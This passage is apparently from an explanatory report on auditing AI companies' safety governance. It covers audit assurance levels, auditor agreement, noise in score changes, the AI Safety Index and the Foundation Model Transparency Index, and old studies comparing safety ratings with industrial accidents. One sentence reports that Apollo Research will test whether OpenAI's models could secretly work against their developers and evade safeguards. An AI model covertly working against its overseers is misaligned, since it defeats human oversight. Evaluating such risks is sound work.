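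| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Checks all important claims directly, but assumes that the monitoring equipment works | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records | Assumes that the company may be trying to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Both 2027 dates depended on significant investment starting soon. Brundage and colleagues estimated, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

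A level 1 auditor could read the release policy and notice that it doesn't cover internal models, but could not tell whether staff follow it. A level 2 auditor could compare the policy with the release records and confirm that the company carried out the review for a particular launch. A level 3 auditor would see release decisions as the company made them. Only level 4 audits are designed to catch a company that runs a secret copy of a model with its safeguards removed.

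A high rating at a low assurance level is weak evidence, because many companies with poor practices could get the same rating. Suppose half of all developers carry out their release reviews and the other half have them only on paper. A short audit that relies on company statements might give a high rating to 95% of the developers with real reviews and 70% of those with paper ones. A high rating would raise the chance that a developer's reviews are real from 50% to only 58%. If a deeper audit still gave a high rating to 95% of the first group but to just 20% of the second, the chance would rise to 83%.

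A bad rating from a short audit can be quite informative. With the same invented percentages, a developer that received a bad rating would have an 86% chance of having only paper reviews. If an auditor with little access still finds a glaring problem, it is probably real.

Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing model behaviour automatically. A yearly maturity score best suits the parts of a company that change slowly. An auditor who checked the release review in January can't vouch for a June launch if the company has since replaced half its reviewers.

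### Would another auditor give the same score?

Even with good access, auditors may disagree. Workplace safety has some of the few measurements of how much, usually as a *weighted kappa*. The basic version of kappa compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings differ by only a step or two. *Safety management systems* (Kuusisto, 2000) compared ratings at 11 companies in the United States and Finland. *Occupational Health and Safety Management Audit Instruments* (Bigelow and Robson, 2005) reviewed that work and a 2003 test of two expert auditors.

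| Raters | Workplaces | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Kuusisto and each company's own evaluator | 6 American companies | −0.03 to 0.47 |
| Kuusisto and students with the same evidence | 3 Finnish companies | 0.36 to 0.83 |
| Kuusisto and four company members, using a new method | 1 Finnish company | 0.06 to 0.36 |
| Kuusisto and four company members, using a revised version | 1 Finnish company | 0.38 to 0.58 |
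| Two expert auditors | 4 workplaces | 0.12 to 0.28 |

According to Bigelow and Robson, researchers generally look for at least 0.70. The two experts fell far short of this, although both had doctorates and more than 15 years of experience and had helped to design the audit method. They spent one day at each workplace and scored 102 items from 0 to 5 without discussing them. Their average scores differed significantly at two of the four workplaces. They thought the short visits and the six-point scale might have contributed to the disagreement.

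In the American companies, the insiders were usually harsher than Kuusisto, the outsider. At one company, a safety director with six months in the job gave mostly 1s and 2s on a four-point scale where Kuusisto gave mostly 3s and 4s. At another, a plant with almost 3,000 employees, Kuusisto thought the three-hour visit was too short. The Finnish students did better, probably because they had the same information as Kuusisto and a similar background. Some disagreement between auditors may therefore come from what they see rather than how they judge it.

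Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. At one American company, Kuusisto and the company's evaluator gave the same rating on 24 of 30 activities, yet their kappa was 0. The evaluator had given the top mark to everything, so the formula treated all their agreement as chance. Some of the low kappa values may partly reflect companies where nearly every activity scored well.

A total score can hide disagreement too. When five people rated one Finnish company with Kuusisto's new method, the employees' safety representative gave the lowest total, 51, and the safety manager gave the highest, 73. Kuusisto and the safety director both gave a total of 55, but for following up on accidents and illness, Kuusisto gave the company 50 and the safety director gave it 20.

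Auditors agree much more closely on narrow questions. Yamin tested a checklist for one procedure, locking off a machine's power before anyone works on it, at ten businesses and found strong agreement between auditors (kappa 0.84). Two auditors of an AI company should likewise agree on whether a dated review came before each of 25 releases. They are less likely to agree on whether the company's review process is mature. However, a company could pass the narrower check even if its reviewers approved everything in five minutes.

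According to the Institute for Work & Health's *OHS management audits differ in what they assess and how*, low agreement matters most when auditors track progress or certify that an organisation has reached a certain level. Governance maturity scores are meant to serve both purposes.

### Who audits AI companies in December 2026

An internal audit team can check a release review year-round and already has access to the records. But Brundage and colleagues consider such teams too dependent on the company to reassure outsiders. Homewood and colleagues therefore recommend outside compliance reviews, ideally every 12 months. By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning them.

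A company could truthfully claim to have had an outside review after very different levels of scrutiny. In the minimal version Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks at public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the most thorough version, specialists join the accountants, examine technical systems and interview staff. The company then publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

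The main jurisdictions that regulate frontier AI do not yet legally require a full organisational audit. California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to hire an auditor. In the European Union, companies can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The Code's third draft recommended that companies assess whether they would adhere to their own frameworks. The final version, from July 2025, also asks for independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions.

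In the United States, the most specific commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee overseeing all three. Both the internal team and the outside assessor must assess whether the controls work as intended, so the accord covers operating effectiveness. But National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it is not legally binding, carries no penalties and sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test.

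In early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the dated commitments listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors' findings have no deadline, so a company could meet every date before its auditor had found anything. The auditor could also spend the first month without agreed standards to audit against.

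In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. This arrangement looks closer to assurance level 2 than to level 1, though the exclusions keep it short of level 3.

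Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has a lower tier of access and needs the company's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, another evaluator, for its work and also runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that anyone embedded in a lab should have no other significant business with it. Brundage and colleagues also want strict boundaries between auditing and consulting, and warn that an auditor may hesitate to criticise a company that can withhold future work or access.

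In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of these technical assignments, as ITPro describes them, is an audit of how OpenAI decides to release a model.

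No AI company appears to have published a maturity score based on repeated audits with inside access. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest, because METR had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. But METR will publish risk assessments rather than a level or grade, so readers will have to compare the assessments themselves to judge whether Anthropic's governance has improved.

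## What a change in the score between two audits means

Suppose auditors give an AI developer 58 points out of 100 one year and 66 the next. The company may have improved, but it may also have been scored by more lenient auditors, published more documents or learnt what auditors like to see. To tell these apart, a reader first needs to know how much the score would move if nothing at the company had changed.

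### How much of a change could be noise

Any score is the sum of two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a company would get if a great many equally good teams audited it at the same time. The error is the difference between that average and the score one team gave, which might come from a harsh assessor or an unlucky sample of records. A true score in this sense includes credit for a policy that nobody follows if every team gives that credit.

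Expressed as a number from 0 to 1, reliability is the share of the variance in companies' scores that comes from differences in their true scores. The typical size of the error is called the *standard error of measurement*:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the companies' scores are spread. With an SD of 10 points and a reliability of 0.8, the standard error is 10 × √(1 − 0.8), or about 4.5 points.

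A change between two audits contains the errors of both, so its standard error is √2 times as large as a single score's, or about 6.3 points. To be distinguishable from noise at the usual 95% level, a change has to exceed 1.96 times that figure, or about 12 points. The developer's 8-point rise is below that threshold, and two audits would differ by 8 points or more about one time in five even if the true score had not changed.

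The company may have improved even if its score changed by 12 points or less between the two audits. If its true score had risen by 8 points, the audits would show a change of more than 12 points only about a quarter of the time, so a 12-point threshold misses most improvements of that size.

A reliability of 0.8 may also be optimistic, because auditors agreed poorly in most of the workplace safety comparisons that Bigelow and Robson reviewed. At a reliability of 0.5, the threshold rises to about 20 points. If reliability is 0.8, having two teams audit the company separately each time and averaging their scores would lower the threshold from 12 points to about 9. Extra years of audits help less, because a straight line fitted to five yearly scores would still have to rise by about 11 points in total.

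These figures are correct only if the errors at different audits are unrelated. If the same assessor does both audits and is always 5 points too harsh, the error cancels out, and a smaller change becomes meaningful. If a colleague who is 5 points too generous does the second audit instead, the score rises by 10 points even if nothing at the company has changed.

### Other reasons a score moves

| Cause | What happens | How to detect it |
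|---|---|---|
| New criteria | The assessor adds, drops or rewords criteria | Rescore the old evidence on the new criteria |
| New assessors | A harsher or more lenient team takes over | Have both teams score some of the same evidence separately |
| More disclosure | The company reveals practices it already had | Check when each practice began, not when the company revealed it |
| Regression to the mean | An unusually high or low score moves back towards the average | Compare the company with others that had similar scores |
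| Practice at being audited | Staff learn which documents and answers earn marks | Make unannounced checks, or test the same practice in a new way |
| Real improvement or decay | The company manages its risks better or worse | Look for dated records of the change, such as releases that reviewers delayed |

Regression to the mean can make a useless improvement programme look effective. A very low score usually reflects some bad luck as well as bad practice, and the bad luck is unlikely to repeat itself. The expected score at the next audit, if nothing changes, is:

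expected next score = average + reliability × (observed score − average)

If the average score is 50 and the reliability is 0.8, companies that scored 30 should average 34 at the next audit. If a regulator made them all hire consultants, they would gain those 4 points on average even if the consultants had no effect. To tell whether the consultants helped, the regulator needs to compare these companies with similar low scorers that hired nobody, which would also gain about 4 points.

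When the criteria change between audits, an assessor can make the scores comparable by *bridging*, which means rescoring the earlier evidence on the new criteria. Suppose a company scored 60 in 2025 and 52 in 2026, after the assessor had made the criteria stricter. The assessor rescores the 2025 evidence on the 2026 criteria and gets 47. The stricter criteria therefore lowered the 2025 score by 13 points, and on the same criteria the company gained 5. Publishing only the original scores would have shown a decline, although the company may have improved slightly.

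Bridging only works if the assessor has kept the old evidence and that evidence covers the new criteria. If the 2026 criteria cover internal use of models and nobody collected evidence on it in 2025, the company's rescored 2025 mark would be low because of the missing evidence, and its improvement would look larger than it was. The assessor should leave such criteria out of the comparison. The people rescoring should also not know which year each file comes from, since they may expect the later one to be better.

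An industry's average score can also change because the list of companies changes. It falls when a low-scoring company joins and rises when one leaves, which might happen if companies stop taking part after an accident.

### The AI Safety Index from 2024 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded leading AI companies four times. For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. They sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing.

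Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

The Future of Life Institute began the series with the *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), then published a summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025) and a winter edition that December.

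| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI made their largest gains between the first two editions, when the institute also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33. Without bridging, nobody can tell how much of those gains came from changes at the companies. The last two editions are easier to compare because the institute kept all 35 indicators and added only two, on major safety incidents and military use.

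Only four of the seven experts who graded in Summer 2026 had also graded in Summer 2025. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. A consistently strict panel would lower every score but have little effect on the trend, while a change in the panel's membership could affect both.

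The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the index's reliability, but they can roughly estimate the noise. Suppose five experts grade each domain, and their grades for the same company typically vary by 0.7, about the gap between a C and a B−. If their errors are independent, an overall score would have to change by about 0.35 between editions to stand out from noise. Of the seven companies in both the Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, only xAI had a change that large, a fall of 0.58.

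Letter grades make small changes look bigger. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between the last two editions, and its grade in the institute's table dropped from C+ to C. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, but its grade stayed at C. If seven experts had graded OpenAI in all six domains, lowering four of the 42 grades by one step would have been enough to reduce its score by 0.03. Elsewhere in the same document, the institute describes OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+.

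Disclosure may explain some of the larger movements. Meta did not answer the Winter 2025 survey but answered the next one, and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI answered the Winter 2025 survey but not the next one, and fell from fourth to seventh. Its grades fell most in governance, from D to F, and information sharing, from C to D. Whistleblowing accounts for 16 of the survey questions and three of the four governance indicators, so a company that doesn't answer gives the reviewers much less to credit. The companies' safety practices may also have contributed, since Meta had published a more detailed safety framework and reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

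Google DeepMind's score rose from 1.76 to 2.08 in the winter edition. The Future of Life Institute credited the company with completing the survey and sharing details of its whistleblower policy. If the policy already existed, sharing it gave the reviewers more information without changing the company's governance.

### Anthropic's steady score and the weakened pause pledges

Anthropic scored 2.64 in Summer 2025 and 2.66 a year later. Its domain grades moved much more.

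| Domain | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | B | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C+ | B− |
| Safety frameworks | C | C+ | B− |
| Existential safety | D | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | A− | B− | B |
| Information sharing | A− | A− | B+ |

Over the year, the organisation's grades for its safety framework and existential safety rose, while its grades for governance and information sharing fell. These changes offset each other, so the overall score did not show any of them.

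The domain grades also don't reflect an important change in companies' safety commitments. In the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic replaced its pledge with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, and Google DeepMind in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

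Yet all four companies' grades for safety frameworks rose between Summer 2025 and Summer 2026. Anthropic went from C to B−, OpenAI from C to C+, Google DeepMind from D+ to C and Meta from D+ to C−. The companies may have weakened some of the pledges before the Summer 2025 grades. Anthropic's retreat seems more recent, because the institute did not mention it in its Winter 2025 recommendations to the company but asked Anthropic to reverse it in the Summer 2026 ones.

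One explanation is that other parts of the frameworks improved. Reviewers praised Anthropic's framework for its detailed definitions, thresholds and threat models, and for its commitments to outside review. The domain has four broad indicators, so a company could gain more from describing its thresholds well than it loses by no longer promising to stop at them. The change of reviewers may also have contributed.

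Averaging also reduces the effect of strong objections. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". If that reviewer had lowered Anthropic's framework grade by a full letter and six others had kept theirs the same, the company's overall score would have fallen by only 0.02, the same size as its whole change over the year.

Companies have an argument for making a pause conditional, since a developer that stops alone may give the lead to a less careful one. The reviewers replied that if every company can relax when its competitors do, all of them have an incentive to lower their standards together. Even a reader who agrees with the companies may want to know that the promise has changed. Stelling and colleagues, whose 65 fixed criteria for SaferAI cover only the written frameworks, add that without change logs, outsiders can't easily tell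 a sensible revision from a weaker commitment.

A rising score can also hide a decline in one domain. OpenAI's overall score rose from 2.10 to 2.31 in the Winter 2025 edition even though its grade for current harms fell from B to C−, because gains in four other domains outweighed the drop. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) attributed the lower harms grades in that edition largely to recent incidents involving ChatGPT.

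### An index whose criteria changed

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much AI companies disclose about their large general-purpose models, including training data, computing power and use. It awards one point for each of 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes three editions with very different average scores.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Indicators | Who gathered the evidence |
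|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Original 100 | The index team, from public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same 100 | The companies, in their own reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | New set of 100 | Seven companies; the index team for the other six |

The 2024 audit that recorded the 21-point rise used the same indicators as the previous one but collected evidence differently. In their reports, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some gained points just by confirming that they did not use human labour to create training data, which had been true all along. A transparency index measures disclosure, so new disclosure is a real improvement, but the same rise in a governance maturity score could mean only that the auditors had better evidence.

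The 17-point fall in 2025 has several causes. The index team made some indicators harder to satisfy and added others, on subjects such as how companies acquire data. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The list of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index with scores of 26, 32, 14 and 14. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for nearly half the fall. Five companies from the 2024 edition left, which makes even the remaining 9 points hard to interpret.

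Some companies did become more secretive. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model, and Google was late with its documents for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford University (2025). AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. These cases are better evidence of decline than the average, because each compares the same company on the same subject. Scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators could show how widespread the decline was, at least for the subjects that both editions cover.

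### Rewriting old scores

Bridging creates a second version of an old score, which can mislead people if it replaces the first. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, found this in the ESG ratings of Refinitiv, a financial data company. In April 2020 Refinitiv changed its method and also applied the new one to past years. The researchers compared ratings for 2011 to 2017 that they had downloaded before the change with a download made afterwards.

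The median score in the new version of Refinitiv's past ratings was 18% lower. Only 70% of the ratings in the top tenth were there in both versions, so a fund that had bought the best-rated companies would later appear to have bought many that were not among the best-rated. One change was that Refinitiv now gave companies zero on certain measures they did not report, where it had previously given them half marks. An assessor of AI companies who made the same change would lower the past scores of secretive developers without learning anything new about them.

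Refinitiv had announced the new method, but the researchers say it also made changes it did not announce. They compared two downloads made six weeks apart in early 2021 and found that 86% of the historical scores had changed, although the underlying data had changed for only 6% of companies. Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?* reports that a spokesperson rejected the allegation of unannounced changes.

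The new version also made the ratings look better at predicting share returns. In the rewritten data, companies with higher environmental and social scores went on to earn higher returns, by 0.94 percentage points a year for each standard deviation in the score. The original data showed no such link. Berg and colleagues found that the rewrite tended to raise a company's scores for years in which its shares had done well. They suggest that Refinitiv had a commercial reason to strengthen the link, because investors pay for ratings that predict returns.

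A safety rating could go wrong in the same way if an assessor lowered a developer's old scores after an accident. A later study might then find that low scores had predicted the accident, even though people relying on the rating at the time had seen high scores. Researchers who test a rating against accidents therefore need the scores as originally published, with their dates. Assessors can still publish bridged scores beside them to show the trend.

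### How long a score stays valid

Even an accurate score describes an organisation as it was when evidence collection ended. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index on 8 November and published the grades on 2 December. Between those dates, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model.

The next edition went out of date just as quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners, and it lifted the ban on 30 June (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). Both events came after the evidence cut-off and before the grades were published in July. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that by 21 July OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, had also released new models.

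The index's risk assessment domain covers the tests that companies ran on their current flagship models, so readers may learn little from that grade about a model released the following month. The overall grade combines this domain with things that change more slowly, such as a company's legal structure, and has a single publication date.

The arithmetic of measurement error can include ageing. In the earlier example, a fresh score had a standard error of about 4.5 points, which gives a margin of about 9 points either way at the 95% level. Suppose the company's true score also drifts by about 2 points a month, as likely up as down. The variances add, so after *t* months the standard error is:

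standard error after t months = √(4.5² + t × 2²)

After five months, the drift adds as much uncertainty as the original audit did. After a year, the margin has grown from 9 points to about 16. The 2-point drift is invented, but an assessor with several years of audits could estimate a real figure by comparing how much scores differ after long and short gaps.

Steady drift is easier to account for than sudden change. A company can replace its safety framework in a day, and any rating that credited Anthropic for its promise to pause was out of date as soon as the company published the new version.

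## Studies that compare scores with accidents and failures

Researchers have compared safety scores with accidents since at least the 1980s, mostly in mines, factories and transport. They have trouble choosing an outcome measure. Companies can leave minor injuries unreported or send an injured worker back to work early, so injury counts are unreliable. Deaths are much harder to hide, but they are so rare that even a large study may include too few to tell a real difference from chance.

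### NOSA stars and factory injuries

South Africa's NOSA 5-Star System is one of the few ratings that anyone has tested against serious injuries. In the late 1990s, according to Hedlund, its auditors looked at 72 elements divided into about 300 components. One component, safe stacking, included a rule that no stack could be taller than three times the shortest side of its base. Auditors gave points for each component, and a site's effort score was its total as a percentage of the maximum.

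The second part of the rating was an injury rate. NOSA counted incidents that made a worker miss at least one day or shift, and expressed them per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year.

| Stars | Effort score | Incidents per 200,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% or more | 1 or fewer |
| 4 | 75% or more | 2 or fewer |
| 3 | 61% or more | 3 or fewer |
| 2 | 51% or more | 4 or fewer |
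| 1 | 40% or more | 5 or fewer |

A site had to meet both conditions at every level, so a high injury rate could limit its rating however high its effort score was. For example, a factory with an effort score of 95% and an injury rate of 1.5 would get four stars.

Hedlund sent a questionnaire to 399 manufacturing companies that NOSA had rated between 1997 and 1999, and got 234 usable replies. The companies reported their star rating for each year and their number of fatal and permanently disabling injuries, such as the loss of a limb. The table gives the rates per 10,000 workers a year, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. NOSCAR is an elite award that five-star companies compete for.

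| Rating | Deaths | Permanently disabling injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Three stars or fewer | 1.19 (0.24 to 2.39) | 10.0 (6.6 to 13.9) |
| Four stars | 1.50 (0.80 to 2.30) | 3.8 (2.4 to 5.2) |
| Five stars | 0.86 (0.38 to 1.43) | 4.6 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| NOSCAR | 0 (0 to 0.65) | 2.4 (0.9 to 4.3) |
| All South African manufacturing | 1.28 | 18.2 |

Hedlund concluded that the star ratings were a "sound although imperfect predictor" of injury rates. The clearest difference was in disabling injuries, which were much more common at companies with three stars or fewer than at those with four. The difference between four and five stars was less clear. Five-star companies had slightly more disabling injuries than four-star companies but fewer deaths, 9 against 15 in similar-sized workforces. That large a difference in deaths would arise by chance more than one time in five.

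The NOSCAR companies had no deaths, compared with about six expected at the national rate. This is the only statistically strong result for deaths, but it is partly circular because NOSA let only companies without fatal injuries compete for the award and withdrew it from winners that stopped meeting the conditions. The remaining companies had 29 deaths, compared with about 32 expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

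The same companies had 99 disabling injuries, against about 359 expected. That is 72% fewer, but they had only about 8% fewer deaths, which is an odd difference for a safety system. Hedlund suggested that deaths may have different causes, or that the national statistics may be inaccurate. The companies also supplied their own figures, and some may have left out road deaths. But the national figures exclude contractors while NOSA's include them, which makes the NOSA companies look worse.

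### Three distortions in the NOSA results

The first distortion is that injuries help determine the stars. A company with many serious injuries is likely to have many lost-time incidents, which could lower its star rating. Some link between stars and injuries would therefore appear even if the auditors' effort scores were worthless. Hedlund used the stars, but comparing injuries with the effort scores alone would avoid this problem.

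Auditing was also voluntary, and about a third of the companies in the survey had not been audited in all three years. NOSA's auditors generally looked at injuries over the previous 365 days, so a company that skipped an audit after a death could return later with a clean record. Hedlund dealt with some of these gaps by carrying a company's rating into neighbouring years. For example, one five-star company had a death in 1998, the only year it was not audited, and the death still counted against the five-star group. But this could not fully correct for weaker companies that left the scheme after an accident. Their departure would make low-rated companies look safer than they were and hide part of any benefit from a high rating.

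Finally, some companies may have deceived the auditors. In the questionnaire, 72% of respondents disagreed that their company could hide a sensitive safety issue from a NOSA auditor if it wanted to. The companies that thought they could hide one reported worse attitudes to safety, but their star ratings were not detectably lower.

Company size may matter more than any of these. *An Introduction to South African Accident Statistics* (Leger and Macun, 1990) pointed out that NOSA aimed its schemes at large companies, which tend to have lower accident rates anyway. In Hedlund's data, the typical NOSCAR company had 489 employees, compared with 176 for other rated manufacturers. Hedlund doubted that only safe industries had joined, since the sample included foundries and explosives makers. That is a reasonable point about industry, but it doesn't rule out an effect of size, because the study did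 not compare NOSA companies with unrated ones of the same size.

### The dispute over South African mines

Earlier research on mines was much less favourable to star ratings. Eisner and Leger (1988), in *Safety in South African mines*, found that the reported injury rate fell rapidly over a decade while the fatality rate in underground gold and coal mines stayed the same. They saw no evidence that the mines had become safer. The death rate in underground coal mining averaged eight times the British rate and more than double the American rate.

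The industry responded in *Discussion* (Wagner, Watts and colleagues, 1988). Wagner, replying for the Chamber of Mines, objected that the paper portrayed the industry as caring little about its workers and led casual readers to think the industry was deliberately misinforming the public. In their answer, Eisner and Leger disclosed that Eisner had advised lawyers for some of the families after a colliery explosion in 1983. Both sides therefore had connections that readers should know about. Their argument was about accident statistics and does not settle whether mines with more stars were safer.

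In the same year, Eisner and Leger separately tested whether a mining version of the International Safety Rating tracked safety. According to Bigelow and Robson, the study used data from 33 sites to calculate how closely star ratings correlated with deaths and with reportable injuries. If sites with more stars were safer, the correlations should have been negative.

| Outcome | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
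| Death rate | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Reportable injury rate | 0.07 | 0.02 |

None of the four correlations was statistically significant. But with 33 sites, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.34 in either direction to reach significance, and Bigelow and Robson think each year's figures may have covered only half the sites. If the true correlation with deaths were −0.23, researchers would need almost 150 mines to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test could have ruled out a strong link between stars and deaths, but not a modest one.

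The ratings also varied too little. In 1986, 58% of the mines had five stars and another 27% had four, although several five-star mines regularly had several deaths a year. Eisner and Leger suspected, without proof, that the auditing was biased. They also criticised the scoring, which gave 260 points for setting standards and procedures to maintain them but only 40 for the compliance that auditors observed.

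In 1991, Guastello reanalysed data from South African gold mines, Australian coal mines and North American industry, and also found that the International Safety Rating had no discernible effect on accident rates, but withdrew the significance tests two years later.

Hedlund objected that these researchers had treated a failure to find a link as evidence that there was none. When nearly every mine has four or five stars, a test has little chance of detecting a difference. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to Hedlund's own survey, where 84% of the ratings were four stars or higher. If the ratings are too bunched for research, they are also of little use to a worker choosing between two mines.

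The Leon Commission's *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into Safety and Health* (1995) covered South African mining. About 80% of mines had ratings of four or five stars, yet the government's chief mining engineer considered their accident levels unacceptable. The commission accepted that rating systems might have helped at some mines, but it found no perceptible effect on deaths and major injuries across the industry and saw "no basis for encouraging the adoption of these systems".

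The commission also relied on three disasters at mines with four or five stars. These show that a high rating did not guarantee safety, but they are weak evidence on whether highly rated mines were safer than others. If 80% of mines were highly rated and ratings were unrelated to danger, three disasters chosen at random would all be at highly rated mines about half the time.

### Larger tests in Ontario and American trucking

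*Developing leading indicators from OHS management audit data* (2017) compared safety audit scores with later workers' compensation claims at 1,240 firms in the Canadian province of Ontario. Each firm went through one or two audits between 2007 and 2010, and the audit had 122 items on 17 elements of safety management. A sample this large can detect weaker links than a smaller one can, but the researchers could not establish that the scores predicted the claims.

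The items within each element of the audit agreed closely, with consistency coefficients of at least 0.83, but the audit scores did not generally predict claims. Claims are an imperfect outcome measure because some injured workers never file one. This is still a more demanding test than Hedlund's, because the audits came before the outcomes and the researchers did not rely on companies to recall their own injuries.

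*The Effectiveness of Motor Carrier Safety Audits* (Moses and Savage, 1992) covers 13,053 American trucking firms that federal inspectors had audited between 1986 and 1989. The inspectors spent two or three hours at a firm's offices asking managers yes-or-no questions about matters such as hiring, maintenance and drivers' hours. They did not inspect trucks or test drivers.

| Rating | Firms | Accidents per million miles | Deaths and injuries per million miles |
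|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | 5,674 | 5.28 | 0.32 |
| Conditional | 6,683 | 3.13 | 0.29 |
| Unsatisfactory | 696 | 5.63 | 0.42 |

Firms with the worst rating had 35% more deaths and injuries per mile than the other two groups combined. But firms with the middle rating, "conditional", had the fewest accidents. Many of them were small firms that inspectors had only recently discovered, and inspectors typically rated such firms conditional until they had a track record.

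Moses and Savage then looked at individual questions, adjusting for mileage, trip length and cargo type. Some answers were related to accidents in the expected way. Firms without a safety director had 20% more accidents, and firms that did not check new drivers' backgrounds with outside sources had 14% more deaths and injuries. Firms that did not file accident reports had about three times as many deaths and injuries, although this may be partly because firms with no accidents have nothing to report.

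On many other questions, firms that gave the worse answer had fewer accidents. Firms with no policy on monitoring speed, for example, had about 19% fewer. Inspectors told Moses and Savage that many small firms operated safely but did not know which documents the government wanted, while some larger firms had the documents but did not follow the practices in them.

This caused a problem when Moses and Savage estimated the benefit of a second inspection. Firms gave better answers the second time, but the full equation predicted 40% more accidents from those answers. When they kept only the questions that were related to accidents in the expected direction, the equation predicted 30% fewer. They preferred the second estimate, but choosing questions after seeing the results biases the estimate in the audit's favour, and both figures are predictions rather than counts of accidents after reinspection.

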